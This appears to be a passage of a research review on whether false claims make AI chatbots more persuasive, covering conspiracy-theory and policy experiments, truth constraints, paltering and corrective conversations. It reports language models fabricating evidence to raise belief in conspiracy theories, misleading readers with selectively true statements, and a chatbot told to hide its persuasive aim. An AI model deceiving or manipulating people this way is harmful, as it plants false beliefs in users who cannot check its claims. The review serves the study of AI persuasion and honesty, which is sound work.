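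Both models had permission to lie, so permission alone doesn't explain the difference in those numbers. A model arguing against a false theory has plenty of true evidence, so inventing more would add little to its case. Made-up evidence would do much more to strengthen the case for the theory, which otherwise rests on a few coincidences and unanswered questions.

A little probability shows why strong true evidence for a false conclusion is scarce. Suppose that a certain kind of document, such as a signed order to destroy the records, is 100 times as likely to turn up if there was a cover-up as it is if there was none. The chance that it turns up when there was a cover-up can't be more than 1. So if there was no cover-up, the chance of finding such a document is at most 1 in 100:

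```
chance if false = (chance if true) / 100  ≤  1 / 100
```

Weaker evidence that is only twice as likely if the theory is true has at most a one in two chance of existing if the theory is false. True evidence for a false theory is therefore mostly weak, and stronger evidence exists less often. A persuader can still make an honest case for a false theory if it can search thousands of records, because it will find some striking coincidences. A persuader that is free to invent evidence can describe something as strong as the signed order without searching.

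There is no such limit for a true conclusion. If the cover-up did happen, the signed order may well exist, and a model could then mention it without making it up. Replacing a false claim with a true one then reduces persuasiveness only a little, because an equally strong true claim is usually available.

If this is right, whether false claims persuade better than true ones depends on how much real evidence supports the position being argued. False claims help by supplying evidence that doesn't exist, such as a signed order. That advantage should be large when the model argues for a false conspiracy theory and small when it argues for a true one, even if the model, instruction and reader are the same.

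The argument describes how strong the evidence should look to a careful reasoner, but people can be moved by a vivid detail that proves very little. GPT-4o still raised belief by 7.6 points when it complied with both instructions, which seems like a lot for a few coincidences. Perhaps weak evidence can be quite persuasive when a fluent chatbot presents it to someone already half inclined to believe. To the extent that this is true, a persuader gains less from inventing stronger evidence.

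A direct test would compare bunking for false theories with bunking for theories that have turned out to be true. Requiring accurate claims should make bunking much less effective for the false theories than for the true ones. But if 91 percent of the theories in Study 3 were false, as in the studies overall, fewer than 40 of its bunking conversations would be about other theories, too few to measure a difference of 4 points. Researchers would have to assign the theories instead of letting people choose them, and find participants who didn't already know which were true.

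### Whether the model knows which claims are false

An instruction to be accurate can remove only the false claims that a model can recognize. GPT-4o evidently recognized most of its own, because the share of false claims fell by about three quarters, to 5.9 percent, when the prompt forbade them. Costello and colleagues conclude that the model's false claims had been at least partly deliberate, not just mistakes. The remaining 5.9 percent may be roughly its normal error rate, since it is close to the 4.5 percent the model produced in Study 2 when it argued for the better-supported side.

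Other models may be less able to recognize which of their claims are invented. Wei and colleagues trained AI prosecutors on old criminal trials, then asked the same models whether claims they had invented were true of the case. One claim came from the trial of Francis Smith, who killed a man during a ghost scare in 1804. The AI prosecutor had asserted that nobody reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing, but the list of evidence did not establish this.

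The researchers asked models about false claims they had made, using two settings. In one, the model saw only the evidence and the claim. In the other, a judge interrupted the model's argument just before the point where it had made the claim and required a truthful answer. Models accepted more of the false claims when interrupted mid-argument. They also became worse at recognizing these false claims as their persuasion training went on, even though the claims became more obviously invented.

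A truth constraint would probably achieve less with a model like that than it did with GPT-4o. The model might try to follow the instruction and still present fabrications as evidence. Better recognition of fabrications would not be enough to fix this. Wei and colleagues trained models to detect fabrications, and that training alone did not reliably make the models' persuasion more honest.

Combining three methods gave a better balance between persuasion and honesty than using any of them alone. The researchers described the acceptable strategies in the prompt, fine-tuned the models on a small number of honest examples, and took away reward during training when a model used a dishonest strategy. The combination brought the two small models to about the level of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Wei and colleagues nevertheless describe the trade-off as difficult. Their prosecutors had to work from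 a fixed list of evidence, so they could not honestly strengthen a weak case. A truthful advocate for a conspiracy theory faces the same difficulty. The juror in these experiments was a language model rather than a person.

### The same instruction on policy issues

Most political disagreements, unlike the conspiracy theories in Study 3, have real evidence on both sides. If false claims help mainly when strong true ones are missing, restricting a model to accurate claims should reduce its persuasiveness much less on political issues than on conspiracy theories.

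Policy experiments point the same way, though only indirectly. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to fabricate, it did not become more persuasive. In their 2026 comparison of AI with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Neither result comes from running the same model with and without a demand for accuracy, the comparison that made Study 3 informative.

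Such an experiment could detect even a small advantage from false claims. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made roughly 25 claims per conversation, of which nine or ten were false. If a truth constraint led the model to replace three quarters of the false claims, as it did with conspiracy theories, about seven claims would change. The fabrication experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of 1.4 points, so an equally precise experiment with a truth constraint could detect an advantage of 0.2 points per false claim, a tenth of the figure that Study 3 implies.

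It would be difficult to keep the number of claims the same. A cautious model might drop its doubtful claims without replacing them, going from 25 claims to 15 or 16. On the logarithmic curve, where halving the number of claims lowers the effect by 2.6 points, that drop alone would lower it by about 1.8 points, even if falsehood made no difference.

Hackenburg and colleagues faced a similar problem when they wanted an AI to write messages as short as those of human debaters. Models followed the instruction about length only loosely, with some writing too much and others too little. So the researchers changed the requested length each day, based on what the model had written so far. The same method could hold the number of claims steady:

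```
today's target = (G − p × M) / (1 − p)
```

Here G is the average number of claims per conversation the researchers want by the end, M is the average so far, and p is the share of conversations they have already collected. If they want 25 claims per conversation and the truthful model has averaged 21 over the first half, they should ask for 29 per conversation in the second half. The truthful model might not be able to find that many accurate claims on every topic. A policy issue where it couldn't would be more like a conspiracy theory, with too little true evidence on one side for a persuader that relies on many facts.

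## How well messages persuade when nearly every claim is accurate

Some chatbots make almost no false claims even when nobody tells them to be accurate. Their conversations show how far a model can persuade people without false claims, but not whether adding some would have made it more persuasive. A message that moves people by 12 points with only true claims might have moved them by 15 with a few false ones. How well accurate messages persuade may also depend on whether their conclusion is true, since there is more true evidence for a true conclusion than for a false conspiracy theory.

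### Accurate arguments against conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested debunking on 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. GPT-4 Turbo argued against the theories of some participants and discussed a neutral topic with a control group. The conversations had three rounds, as in the researchers' later debunking experiments. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment (95 percent interval 13.8 to 19.7) and by 12.3 points more in the second (10.1 to 14.7). The effect in the first experiment had not faded two months later.

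A professional fact-checker assessed all 128 claims in example conversations that the researchers chose to represent the 11 main types of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 true, one misleading and none false.

A sample of 128 can miss a low rate of false claims. If 2.3 percent of all claims were false, a random sample of this size would still contain none about one time in twenty:

```
(1 − 0.023)^128 ≈ 0.05
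```

If the sample contained one conversation of each type, each had about 12 claims, and a rate of 2.3 percent would mean roughly 0.3 false claims per conversation. The truth-constraint experiment seemed to imply a high value for bunking, 2.5 points per false claim. Even at that value, false claims would have contributed less than one point of the 12 to 17. The true rate could be higher than 2.3 percent, because the researchers picked the conversations as examples and only one person checked them. But it would have to be many times higher for false claims to explain most of the effect.

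About 1.2 percent of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's program of mind-control experiments. The model had the same instructions to argue against it, but belief rose by an estimated 6.5 points relative to the control group. With so few people, the interval runs from −39 to 52, which is too wide to show whether the model raised or lowered belief. The difference between this effect and the effect for other theories is clearer, at 20.6 points (8.0 to 33.1). GPT-4 Turbo apparently could not talk people out of a true belief as it could a false one. It may have lacked good evidence, or it may have stopped arguing and confirmed that the conspiracy was real.

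### Fifteen checked facts against a conversation

If accuracy alone makes facts persuasive, they should persuade in any format. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) compared a conversation to a plain list of facts. They ran one experiment in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and another after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analyses covered 472 and 1,042 people, respectively, who held conspiratorial views of the event.

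Half of the participants talked with a version of Google's Gemini that tried to change their minds. A quarter read a fact-checked list of 15 pieces of information about the event, with citations to news organizations. The other quarter debated with the model about whether cats or dogs make better companions.

| Event | Fall in belief: conversation compared with unrelated chat | Conversation compared with list (95% interval) | List compared with unrelated chat |
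|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt on Trump | 7.0 points | 5.6 points (1.5 to 9.7) | 1.4 points |
| Killing of Kirk | 7.5 points | 6.5 points (3.4 to 9.5) | 1.0 point |

The last column is the difference between the other two. Fifteen accurate facts lowered belief by only about a point, yet a model working from much the same facts lowered it by about seven. Both events happened after the models' training, so the researchers put a summary of news reports into the models' instructions. The summary separated confirmed facts, rumors that investigators had debunked, and open questions. In the Trump experiment, the model had no other information about the event, while in the Kirk experiment it could also search the web.

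The back-and-forth of a conversation may not be the main reason for the gap. In the earlier debunking experiment, belief fell by 11.8 points after people read a single written message containing about 19 claims, not many more than the list contained. That message answered the person's own theory and reasons, whereas everyone in these experiments read the same list. Facts seem to persuade much better when they address what the reader believes. However, the single message dealt mostly with older theories, for which more evidence was available. Jones and colleagues also found that conversations with a model about quiz questions were substantially more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer.

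After the assassination attempt on Trump, almost nobody knew anything about the gunman's motives. In conversations about the attempt, the share of the model's sentences that used evidence and reasoning was 9.7 percentage points lower than in conversations about older conspiracy theories. The model more often stressed how much was still unknown (7.2 points more) and encouraged people to rely on credible sources (6.2 points more). This kind of argument needs few factual claims. The effect was about seven points, around half of what GPT-4 Turbo achieved against mostly older theories. We would expect a smaller effect if few strong true claims were available, but the models and participants also differed.

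In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the model wrongly claimed that he had not been murdered. Only seven of these involved people in the main analysis, and excluding them did not materially change the immediate results. Dropouts are a bigger concern in the Trump experiment, where 32 people abandoned the debunking conversation and nobody abandoned the list. The researchers counted the missing people as unchanged. Under the worst assumptions about who left, the conversation's advantage over the list could disappear in the Trump experiment but not in the Kirk one.

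### An accurate advocate on policy issues

An advocate can find true evidence for either side of a contested policy, but in 2025 the information prompt led models to make many false claims. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) used that prompt word for word with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-terra. They had 1,500 UK adults each talk with it about one of 60 policies. A third of the participants saw no notice, a third saw a label stating that the chatbot was an AI, and the rest saw that label along with the chatbot's persuasive goal and instructions.

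The researchers checked the model's 12,681 claims with the procedure from the 2025 study, and 95.7 percent scored above the cut-off of 50. Just over half of the other 545 claims scored exactly 50, so with a cut-off of 40 only about 2 percent of all claims would count as false. People's agreement rose by 12.6 points from their earlier answers when they saw no notice and by 13.1 points when they saw the AI label.

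False claims can explain only a small part of this. About three quarters of the conversations contained no claim that scored 50 or less. Across all three groups, agreement rose by an average of 10.7 points. If only the 367 conversations with at least one false claim had persuaded anyone, the average rise in those conversations would have been enormous:

```
367 / 1,500 = 0.245
10.7 / 0.245 = 44 points
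```

Participants started at an average of 50, so nearly all of those people would have had to end up close to full agreement. A more realistic calculation uses the roughly 0.3 false claims per conversation among people who saw no notice. At 2.5 points per claim, these would account for 0.7 of the 12.6 points.

The scores don't rule out exaggeration. About a quarter of the claims scored between 51 and 89, and a mostly right but overstated claim could be more persuasive than the precise version. The scorer was also the same GPT-4o system as before, and the 2025 researchers had compared its ratings with human judgments only on messages from an older model.

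GPT-5.6-terra and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o appear to be similarly persuasive, though only 62 percent of GPT-4o's claims were rated accurate under the same prompt. The two studies differed in almost every other respect, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether accuracy affects persuasion.

| | GPT-4o, March 2025 version | GPT-5.6-terra, no notice |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate claims with the information prompt | 62% | 96.3% |
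| Claims per conversation with that prompt | More than 25 | About 8 |
| Shift in agreement | 11.8 points, averaged over all prompts | 12.6 points, information prompt only |
| Comparison | Control group | Each person's earlier answer |
| Policies | Broad set | 60 chosen for large effects in the 2025 study |
| Permitted length | 2 to 10 turns | 2 to 6 rounds |
| Date of fact-check | April to May 2025 | August 2026 |

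Some of these differences favor the newer model. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr deliberately chose policies on which the 2025 conversations had been persuasive, with estimated effects of 10.1 to 21.3 points after small adjustments. The 11.8 points for GPT-4o also include prompts that were less persuasive than the information prompt. Other differences, such as the shorter conversations, work against the newer model. Even identical claims could receive different fact-check results, because the scorer searched the web as it stood on each date.

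We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether GPT-4o's false claims gave it an advantage. But the newer result makes it implausible that an AI needs many false claims to persuade people about policy.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that newer models may be able to provide more information without losing as much accuracy. GPT-5.6-terra made 2.0 claims per message, nearly three times the 2025 average, though that average includes much weaker models and prompts that did not ask for facts. With the same prompt, GPT-4o made about three times as many claims per conversation as GPT-5.6-terra, so the newer model may be more accurate partly because it makes fewer claims. Asking both models for 25 claims on the same policies would show how much accuracy the newer one loses as it makes more claims.

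Accurate claims also persuaded much less when people knew what the chatbot was trying to do. Among participants who saw its goal and instructions, agreement rose by only 6.3 points, although 95.2 percent of the claims were accurate. After adjustment for earlier answers, that was 6.8 points less than with the AI label alone (interval 4.4 to 9.3), so doubts about the source can evidently halve a message's effect without any change in its accuracy. These participants reported silently arguing back more, and about twice as many openly disagreed in the chat. They also saw that the chatbot had been told to hide its aim, which may have made them more suspicious than a simple warning would.

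### Misleading people with true statements

An accuracy score rates each claim separately, so it can't show whether the claims together give a fair picture. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue truthfully for conspiracy theories, it still raised belief in them somewhat. They attribute this to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. The model could emphasize suggestive facts, leave out context, or combine true statements so that they implied something false.

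Suppose a chatbot wants to suggest that NASA faked the Moon landings. It makes three statements:

- The astronauts' photographs from the lunar surface show no stars.
- NASA no longer has its original tapes of the first moonwalk.
- The US government misled the public about the Vietnam War in the same period.

All three claims are true, and a fact-checker would give each a high score. The chatbot leaves out that an exposure short enough for a sunlit landscape is too short to capture stars, that other recordings of the moonwalk survive, and that deception about a war is hardly evidence about a Moon landing.

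A reader who starts out undecided gives the theory odds of 1 to 1. Without the missing context, the reader might assume that each fact is twice as likely if the landings were fake. If the reader also treats the facts as independent, each one doubles the odds:

```
odds = 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1
probability = 8 / 9 = 89%
```

With the context, the reader would see that each fact is about as likely whether the conclusion is true or false, so each factor of 2 would become 1 and the probability would stay at 50 percent. Without it, the three true statements move the reader by 39 points because the reader misjudges how strongly they support the conclusion.

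Paltering complicates the comparison in which a true claim replaces a false one. If the chatbot replaced a claim that a NASA engineer confessed to the hoax with the point about the missing tapes, the conversation would contain one fewer false claim but might mislead the reader just as much. If the new message were equally persuasive, this would show that persuasion did not depend on individual claims being false, but the reader could still end up with a false belief.

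The same applies to policy. The information prompt asked GPT-5.6-terra for the most compelling evidence for one position, and a high accuracy score doesn't measure how much opposing evidence the model left out.

### The most accurate arguments for conspiracy theories

For each of their first three studies, Costello and colleagues also looked at the quarter of bunking conversations with the highest average accuracy. They chose this analysis after seeing the data. The intervals in the table are rough and rest on the assumption that changes in belief varied as much in these conversations as in the rest.

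| | Average accuracy score, all bunking | Rise in belief, all bunking | Rise in the most accurate quarter | Conversations in that quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, no safeguards | 65.0 | 13.6 points | 10.7 points (8 to 14) | 132 |
| Study 2, standard model | 67.5 | 11.9 points | 11.5 points (8 to 15) | 97 |
| Study 3, truth constraint | 85.6 | 4.55 points | 5.12 points (1 to 9) | 94 |

At first sight, accuracy reduced persuasion only slightly. In Study 1, the most accurate quarter of conversations was roughly four points less persuasive than the rest, which must have averaged about 14.6 points. Studies 2 and 3 showed hardly any difference.

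But nobody randomly assigned conversations to be accurate, and the theory and the participant's questions can each affect both accuracy and persuasion. This could hide a large benefit from false claims, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a quarter of the theories have some real evidence behind them, and an accurate model raises belief in these by 11 points. For the rest, the model raises belief by 12 points with false claims but could raise it by only 4 without them.

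| | With false claims allowed | With accurate claims only |
|---|---|---|
| Theories with some evidence (a quarter) | 11 points | 11 points |
| Other theories (three quarters) | 12 points | 4 points |
| Average | 11.75 points | 5.75 points |

Forbidding false claims would cut the average effect in half. An analyst who saw only the first column might conclude that false claims hardly matter, because the accurate conversations were almost as persuasive as the others. These averages are fairly close to the actual ones in Studies 2 and 3.

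The invented example doesn't explain why the most accurate quarter of conversations raised belief by 11.5 points in Study 2 and 5.12 in Study 3. If those conversations were about the same well-supported theories in both studies, they should have been about equally persuasive. The accurate quarter of Study 2 may still have contained some effective false claims, since it was accurate only compared with conversations that averaged 67.5 in accuracy. The truth constraint may also have made the model hedge or change sides. And when nearly all conversations are accurate, the top quarter may no longer be the conversations about the theories with the best evidence.

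Study 3 therefore gives the best available estimate of how much messages with few false claims can persuade people of a false conclusion. Its most accurate quarter suggests a rise in belief of around five points. Accurate messages can increase belief in conspiracy theories, but the gain looks smaller than the effects of accurate debunking or policy advocacy.

### Editing the false claims out of a message

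No published experiment appears to have deleted or replaced the false claims in a model's messages and then shown the original and edited versions to randomly assigned readers. The closest is *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025), in which people debated the small model GPT-4o-mini. The study compared arguments tailored to the person, arguments with fabricated statistics, and a mixture of the two. In the interactive debates, the mixture had a 51 percent chance of changing a participant's initial position, compared with 32 percent for a fixed argument written by a human.

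This difference combines the effects of conversation, personalization and fabrication. Comparing two of the model's strategies would not isolate the effect of the fabricated statistics either, because the model wrote a new argument for each strategy instead of editing the same one.

Single messages would make the missing experiment easier, since researchers could check and edit them before anyone read them. A model could write a message tailored to each participant, and a fact-checking system could identify the false claims. Each participant would randomly receive the original, a version without those claims, or a version that replaced them with true claims of similar relevance. In the earlier debunking experiment, a single tailored message had most of the effect of a full conversation, so using single messages need not reduce persuasion much.

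The number of readers required depends on the difference the researchers want to detect. After accounting for earlier answers and the policy, final attitudes in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had a standard deviation of 19.4 points. With that variation, an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d points at the usual 5 percent threshold requires roughly this many readers for each version:

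```
n = 2 × (2.8 × 19.4 / d)²
```

If replacing the false claims in an argument for a conspiracy theory reduced its effect by 4 points, about the loss in Study 3 when the model complied, 370 readers per version would be enough to detect the difference. For policy messages, the second 2025 experiment did not rule out a loss of about 1.2 points in the most persuasive conversations. Detecting a loss that small would take about 4,100 readers per version.

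## Whether people notice false claims, and what correction undoes

Replacing a false claim with an equally strong true one can change a message's effect only if readers respond to the difference. In a live conversation, they have little chance to check claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert humans, conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims in each, or roughly one every 23 seconds. People also had to read replies of nearly 300 words and write back. The platform ended a conversation after four minutes of inactivity, which left little time for looking things up.

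A reader who can't check a claim has to judge it by how plausible it seems. Suppose readers reject a share d of the false claims and a share f of the true ones. Compared with a true claim, a false claim is then worth:

```
(1 − d) / (1 − f) × (strength of false claim / strength of true claim)
```

False claims can persuade as well as true ones even when readers reject them more often. For example, if readers reject 20 percent of false claims and 15 percent of true ones, and both kinds move the readers who accept them equally far, a false claim has 0.80 / 0.85 = 94 percent of the average effect of a true one. If the freedom to invent makes the false claim move those readers a quarter further, its average effect rises to 118 percent of the true one's.

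### Falsehood and suspicion

After each policy conversation, people rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05, or 0.25% of the variance explained). Some models made far more false claims than others, so the weak correlation was not due to all the persuaders being equally accurate.

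Inaccurate and accurate claims were also equally associated with people feeling that they had learned a lot. This fits the finding that both were about equally associated with persuasion. So people's sense of having learned something is a poor guide to whether what they heard was true.

Mistakes in scoring the claims would weaken the measured correlation with suspicion, but probably not enough to hide a strong one. Even if the measured share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.5 with the real share, the real correlation with suspicion would be 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.10.

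The wording of the question is a bigger limitation. Someone who notices a wrong figure may think it was a mistake, not a lie. The rating also covers the whole conversation, so a person could reject two claims out of 37 and still consider their partner honest. The result shows that people were bad at recognizing which persuaders made the most false claims, but not that they believed every false claim.

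### How people rated a model that was lying

In the conspiracy experiments, people rated the model more favorably when it was bunking than when it was debunking, although it made more false claims. They found its arguments stronger and more of its information new. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), the first version of the paper on bunking, reports that people also found the bunking model more collaborative. In Study 1, it averaged 0.82 on a scale from −2 (adversarial) to 2 (collaborative), and the debunking model averaged 0.41. People rated the two as about equally unbiased.

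Trust in generative AI rose after both kinds of conversation, by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale after bunking and 0.37 after debunking. The differences in trust, argument strength, new information and collaboration also appeared in Study 2. The consent form warned participants that information in the study might not be accurate.

People may prefer a model that agrees with them, so these ratings don't show that they like false claims. But if many had noticed the bunking model inventing evidence, we would expect them to rate its arguments or its impartiality lower, and they rated neither lower.

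One result in the current version of the paper seems to contradict this. Costello and colleagues combined all the conversations in which the model complied, across all four studies, and averaged the ratings of argument strength, new information, collaboration and impartiality. According to the text, this average was 0.23 standard deviations higher for debunking than for bunking (interval 0.16 to 0.30). Yet the paper's discussion still describes the bunking model as the one people rated more favorably.

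Study 4 used newer models, so it could in principle have reversed the overall result. However, the difference in Study 4 would have to be very large. In the first two studies, which had about 48 percent of the participants, bunking was ahead by an average of about 0.25 standard deviations across the four ratings. If the two sides were level in Study 3, which had 20 percent of the participants, the difference x in Study 4 would have to satisfy:

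```
0.48 × (−0.25) + 0.20 × 0 + 0.32 × x = 0.23
x ≈ 1.1 standard deviations
```

The largest difference on any single rating in Study 1 was 0.42. This is only a rough calculation, but a reversed sign or label seems more likely than such a large change. The trust ratings also suggest a reversal. Debunking has an advantage of 0.09 in the combined analysis, but bunking had an advantage of 0.10 in Study 1 and 0.09 in Study 2. The separate results from those two studies are therefore the safer guide to what people thought of the models.

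In the combined analysis, the difference in ratings between bunking and debunking did not clearly depend on how much of a conversation was false (p = .12). This is further, though weak, evidence that people's opinion of a model doesn't depend much on the accuracy of its claims.

### Advisors with a record of being wrong

People might still learn to distrust a model that keeps misleading them. Jones and colleagues tested this in their four quiz experiments, three with undergraduates and one with adults recruited online. Each participant had five discussions with the advisor. In the first four, the advisor was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, and others never did.

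The table shows how often a language model persuaded people in that fifth discussion.

| Experiment | Person's confidence in their own answer | Told the correct answers | Model always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Low | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second | Low | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third | Very high, and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
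| Third | Very high, and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| Fourth | High | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

Without feedback, an advisor's record of being wrong made no detectable difference to how often people followed its advice. With feedback, people followed the always-wrong advisor less often, by 28 percentage points between the first two experiments and by 27 within the third, which is stronger evidence because it randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. But even after four confirmed errors, the advisor in the first experiment changed 61 percent of answers. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40 percent would have changed by chance, because people were so unsure of those answers.

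Feedback also made people more vulnerable to an advisor that had been right. In the fifth discussion of the third experiment, every advisor argued for a wrong answer. People had the correct answer and were on average 95 percent confident in it. An advisor with a confirmed record of being right talked 67 percent of them out of it, compared with 38 percent when people had received no feedback. Earlier accurate claims can evidently make a false one more credible if people know the earlier ones were accurate.

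If the same happens within a single conversation, the persuasive effect of a false claim depends partly on the true claims around it. A regression that assigns every false claim the same effect would not capture this.

People noticed some of the errors even without feedback. At the end of the second experiment, they rated how often the advisor had said incorrect things on a seven-point scale. The always-right advisor averaged 3.0 and the always-wrong one 4.0, a statistically clear difference. Yet people followed the advice of both equally often. They gave the advisor that was wrong half the time a 4.0 as well, so they had only a rough sense of how unreliable each advisor was.

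People can also recognize an error without recognizing a lie. In the first experiment, people who knew that the advisor had been wrong every time rated honest mistakes and instructions to mislead as about equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). The model did have instructions to argue for the wrong answers and explicit permission to say false things. If people usually can't tell mistakes from lies, that may be one reason the ratings of lying in the policy conversations were so weakly related to accuracy.

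### When arguing for the truth helps

People sometimes resist false answers more than true ones. Jones and colleagues combined the discussions in which the advisor disagreed with the person and the advisor's record could not explain the result. Language models won 81 percent of these when arguing for the right answer and 71 percent when arguing for the wrong one. The advantage of arguing for the right answer grew with the person's confidence, from about one percentage point at 50 percent confidence to about 17 at 90 percent.

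Most of that change came from people who started with the right answer. As their confidence rose from 50 to 90 percent, the model's estimated chance of talking them out of it fell from 82 to 60 percent. For people who started with the wrong answer, the chance fell only from 83 to 77 percent. Participants in the conspiracy experiments had to be unsure about their theory, so confidence would have given them little protection.

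Arguing for the truth also had an advantage only in conversation. In part of the third experiment, people saw only a one-line hint stating the advisor's answer. During the first four questions, among people who received no feedback, hints were no better at correcting wrong answers than at overturning right ones.

| | Persuaded when the advisor was right | Persuaded when the advisor was wrong |
|---|---|---|
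| One-line hint | 25% | 32% |
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |

Explaining the answer added 56 percentage points when it was right and only 16 when it was wrong. Readers may have found flaws in the arguments for wrong answers, or the model may have argued for them less well. Across the experiments, language models stopped defending their assigned answer in 8.0 percent of conversations when it was wrong, but in only one of 1,467 when it was right.

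Excluding the conversations in which a model gave up makes the average advantage of truth slightly smaller and statistically uncertain (p = .053). But the link with confidence gets stronger, so models giving up can't explain the whole pattern. Non-compliance complicated the truth-constraint experiment in a similar way.

As in other quizzes, false claims and false conclusions nearly always occurred together, so these results don't isolate the effect of the claims. The language model made a false statement in 94 percent of conversations when it defended a wrong answer and in 7 percent when it defended a right one. For misleading statements, the figures were 68 and 5 percent.

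Only 51 of the 3,563 conversations (1.4 percent) contained a misleading statement but no false one. Models that are allowed to lie apparently use misleading statements alongside false ones rather than instead of them. Newer models may make misleading statements more often. GPT-5 made them in 84 percent of the conversations where it defended a wrong answer, compared with 66 percent for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, while both models made false statements in almost all of these conversations. The rates for misleading statements are less reliable than those for false statements.

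The most useful conversations for judging the effect of a false claim would be those in which a model made one while defending a right answer. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 did this in only 23 conversations, and 11 were about a single question, whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. The model repeatedly said that Mount Everest would stand about 0.15 millimeters high on such a ball, but the correct figure is around 0.04. Twenty-three conversations are too few to show whether such mistakes helped, hurt or made no difference.

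Human persuaders' success rate dropped more than GPT-5's when they argued against the truth. They changed 65 percent of answers when arguing for the truth and 33 percent when arguing against it, compared with 78 and 63 percent for GPT-5. The difference between the two drops could be due to chance. If it is real, people may be better at resisting false arguments from other people than from a language model, or human persuaders may be worse than GPT-5 at making them. The human persuaders did worst when arguing for a wrong answer they had rejected earlier, which suggests that at least part of the problem was in making the argument.

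### What the corrective conversations undid

Costello and colleagues followed bunking with a correction. Participants first had to confirm that they had probably heard false claims. GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and the bunking model's instructions, then rebutted those claims, and participants rated their belief in the theory a third time.

After the correction, belief fell by 19.2 points in Study 1 and 15.4 in Study 2, ending below where it had started. The first version of the paper reported smaller falls of 17.7 and 14.6 points, with final ratings 5.8 and 3.2 points below the starting level. The table uses the current figures and compares the correction with ordinary debunking in the same studies.

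| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in belief after bunking | 13.6 points | 11.9 points |
| Fall during the correction | 19.2 points | 15.4 points |
| Final belief compared with the start | −5.6 points | −3.5 points |
| Fall after ordinary debunking | 12.1 points | 12.9 points |
| Correction's fall beyond that of debunking | 7.1 points | 2.5 points |

In Study 1, the bunking conversation raised belief by 13.6 points, and correcting its false claims then lowered belief by 19.2. Unless the true claims had been lowering belief, the false claims could have added at most 13.6 points, so at least 5.6 points of the fall must have come from something other than cancelling their effect.

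The correction could have lowered belief in the theory further, both through its counterevidence and through the distrust it created. For example, GPT-4o might rebut a claim that a secret document proves a cover-up by explaining what the records really show, which is also an argument against the theory.

The results fit very different accounts of what the false claims contributed. They might have produced the entire 13.6-point rise, with counterevidence and distrust causing a further fall of 5.6 points, or they might have contributed nothing, with counterevidence and distrust producing the whole 19.2-point fall. Subtracting the effect of ordinary debunking doesn't show which account is right. It leaves 7.1 points in Study 1 and 2.5 in Study 2, although the number of false claims per conversation was similar. People who have just become more convinced also have more belief to lose, so a second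 conversation might lower their belief by more than debunking normally does.

The participants may also have felt some pressure to lower their ratings, because they rated the same theory again just after confirming that they had probably heard false claims. All the bunking participants in these studies received the correction, so there was no comparison group to show how much belief would have fallen without it.

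In Study 4, people who had heard a debunking also had a corrective conversation, and the debunking effect persisted, so correction doesn't automatically reverse the first conversation's effect. But GPT-4o's responses probably also treated the theory as false. Even if they rebutted a mistaken detail, the rest would tend to support the same conclusion.

The correction therefore shows that people hadn't become firmly attached to their new beliefs. It doesn't show how long the reversal lasted, because people gave the third rating immediately afterward. Bunking had also raised belief in conspiracy theories the conversation never mentioned, and Costello and colleagues didn't measure those beliefs again after the correction.

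Outside an experiment, few people would receive a correction this thorough. It depended on a complete record of the conversation and on participants staying to hear the rebuttal.

### When the facts change and the opinion doesn't

Experiments with statements by human politicians have found that correction can repair people's factual beliefs while leaving their political attitudes mostly unchanged. Barrera, Guriev and colleagues (2020), in *Facts, alternative facts, and fact checking in times of post-truth politics*, studied 2,480 French voters during the 2017 presidential campaign. Some read misleading statements about immigration by Marine Le Pen, the far-right candidate. Others read the same statements followed by official figures, the official figures alone, or nothing. Her statements raised the share who intended to vote for her by about 5 percentage points with or without the correction,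 even though most people who saw the official figures learned them. The correction did weaken the statements' effect on one related opinion, reducing the increase in the share who thought refugees came for economic reasons from 13 points to 7. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, likewise found that fact-checks of Donald Trump improved people's factual beliefs, even among his supporters, but had no measurable effect on their attitudes toward him.

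An effect that survives correction may not have depended on the false claims. Le Pen's statements also contained an argument, and they drew attention to immigration, an issue that favored her. Barrera and colleagues think this attention explains at least part of the result. To measure what the false figures added, they would have needed the replacement comparison, with another group reading the same argument with accurate figures. The group that read only official figures can't be used for this because it never saw her argument.

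Correction may have worked better in the conspiracy experiments because participants rated whether a theory was true, and evidence against the theory bears directly on that. A vote or an opinion of a candidate depends on values, loyalties and many other facts, so correcting one figure may change little. Attitudes toward a policy probably fall in between. Someone who supported a railway because a chatbot understated the journey time might change their mind on learning the real one, or might keep supporting it for other reasons the chatbot gave.

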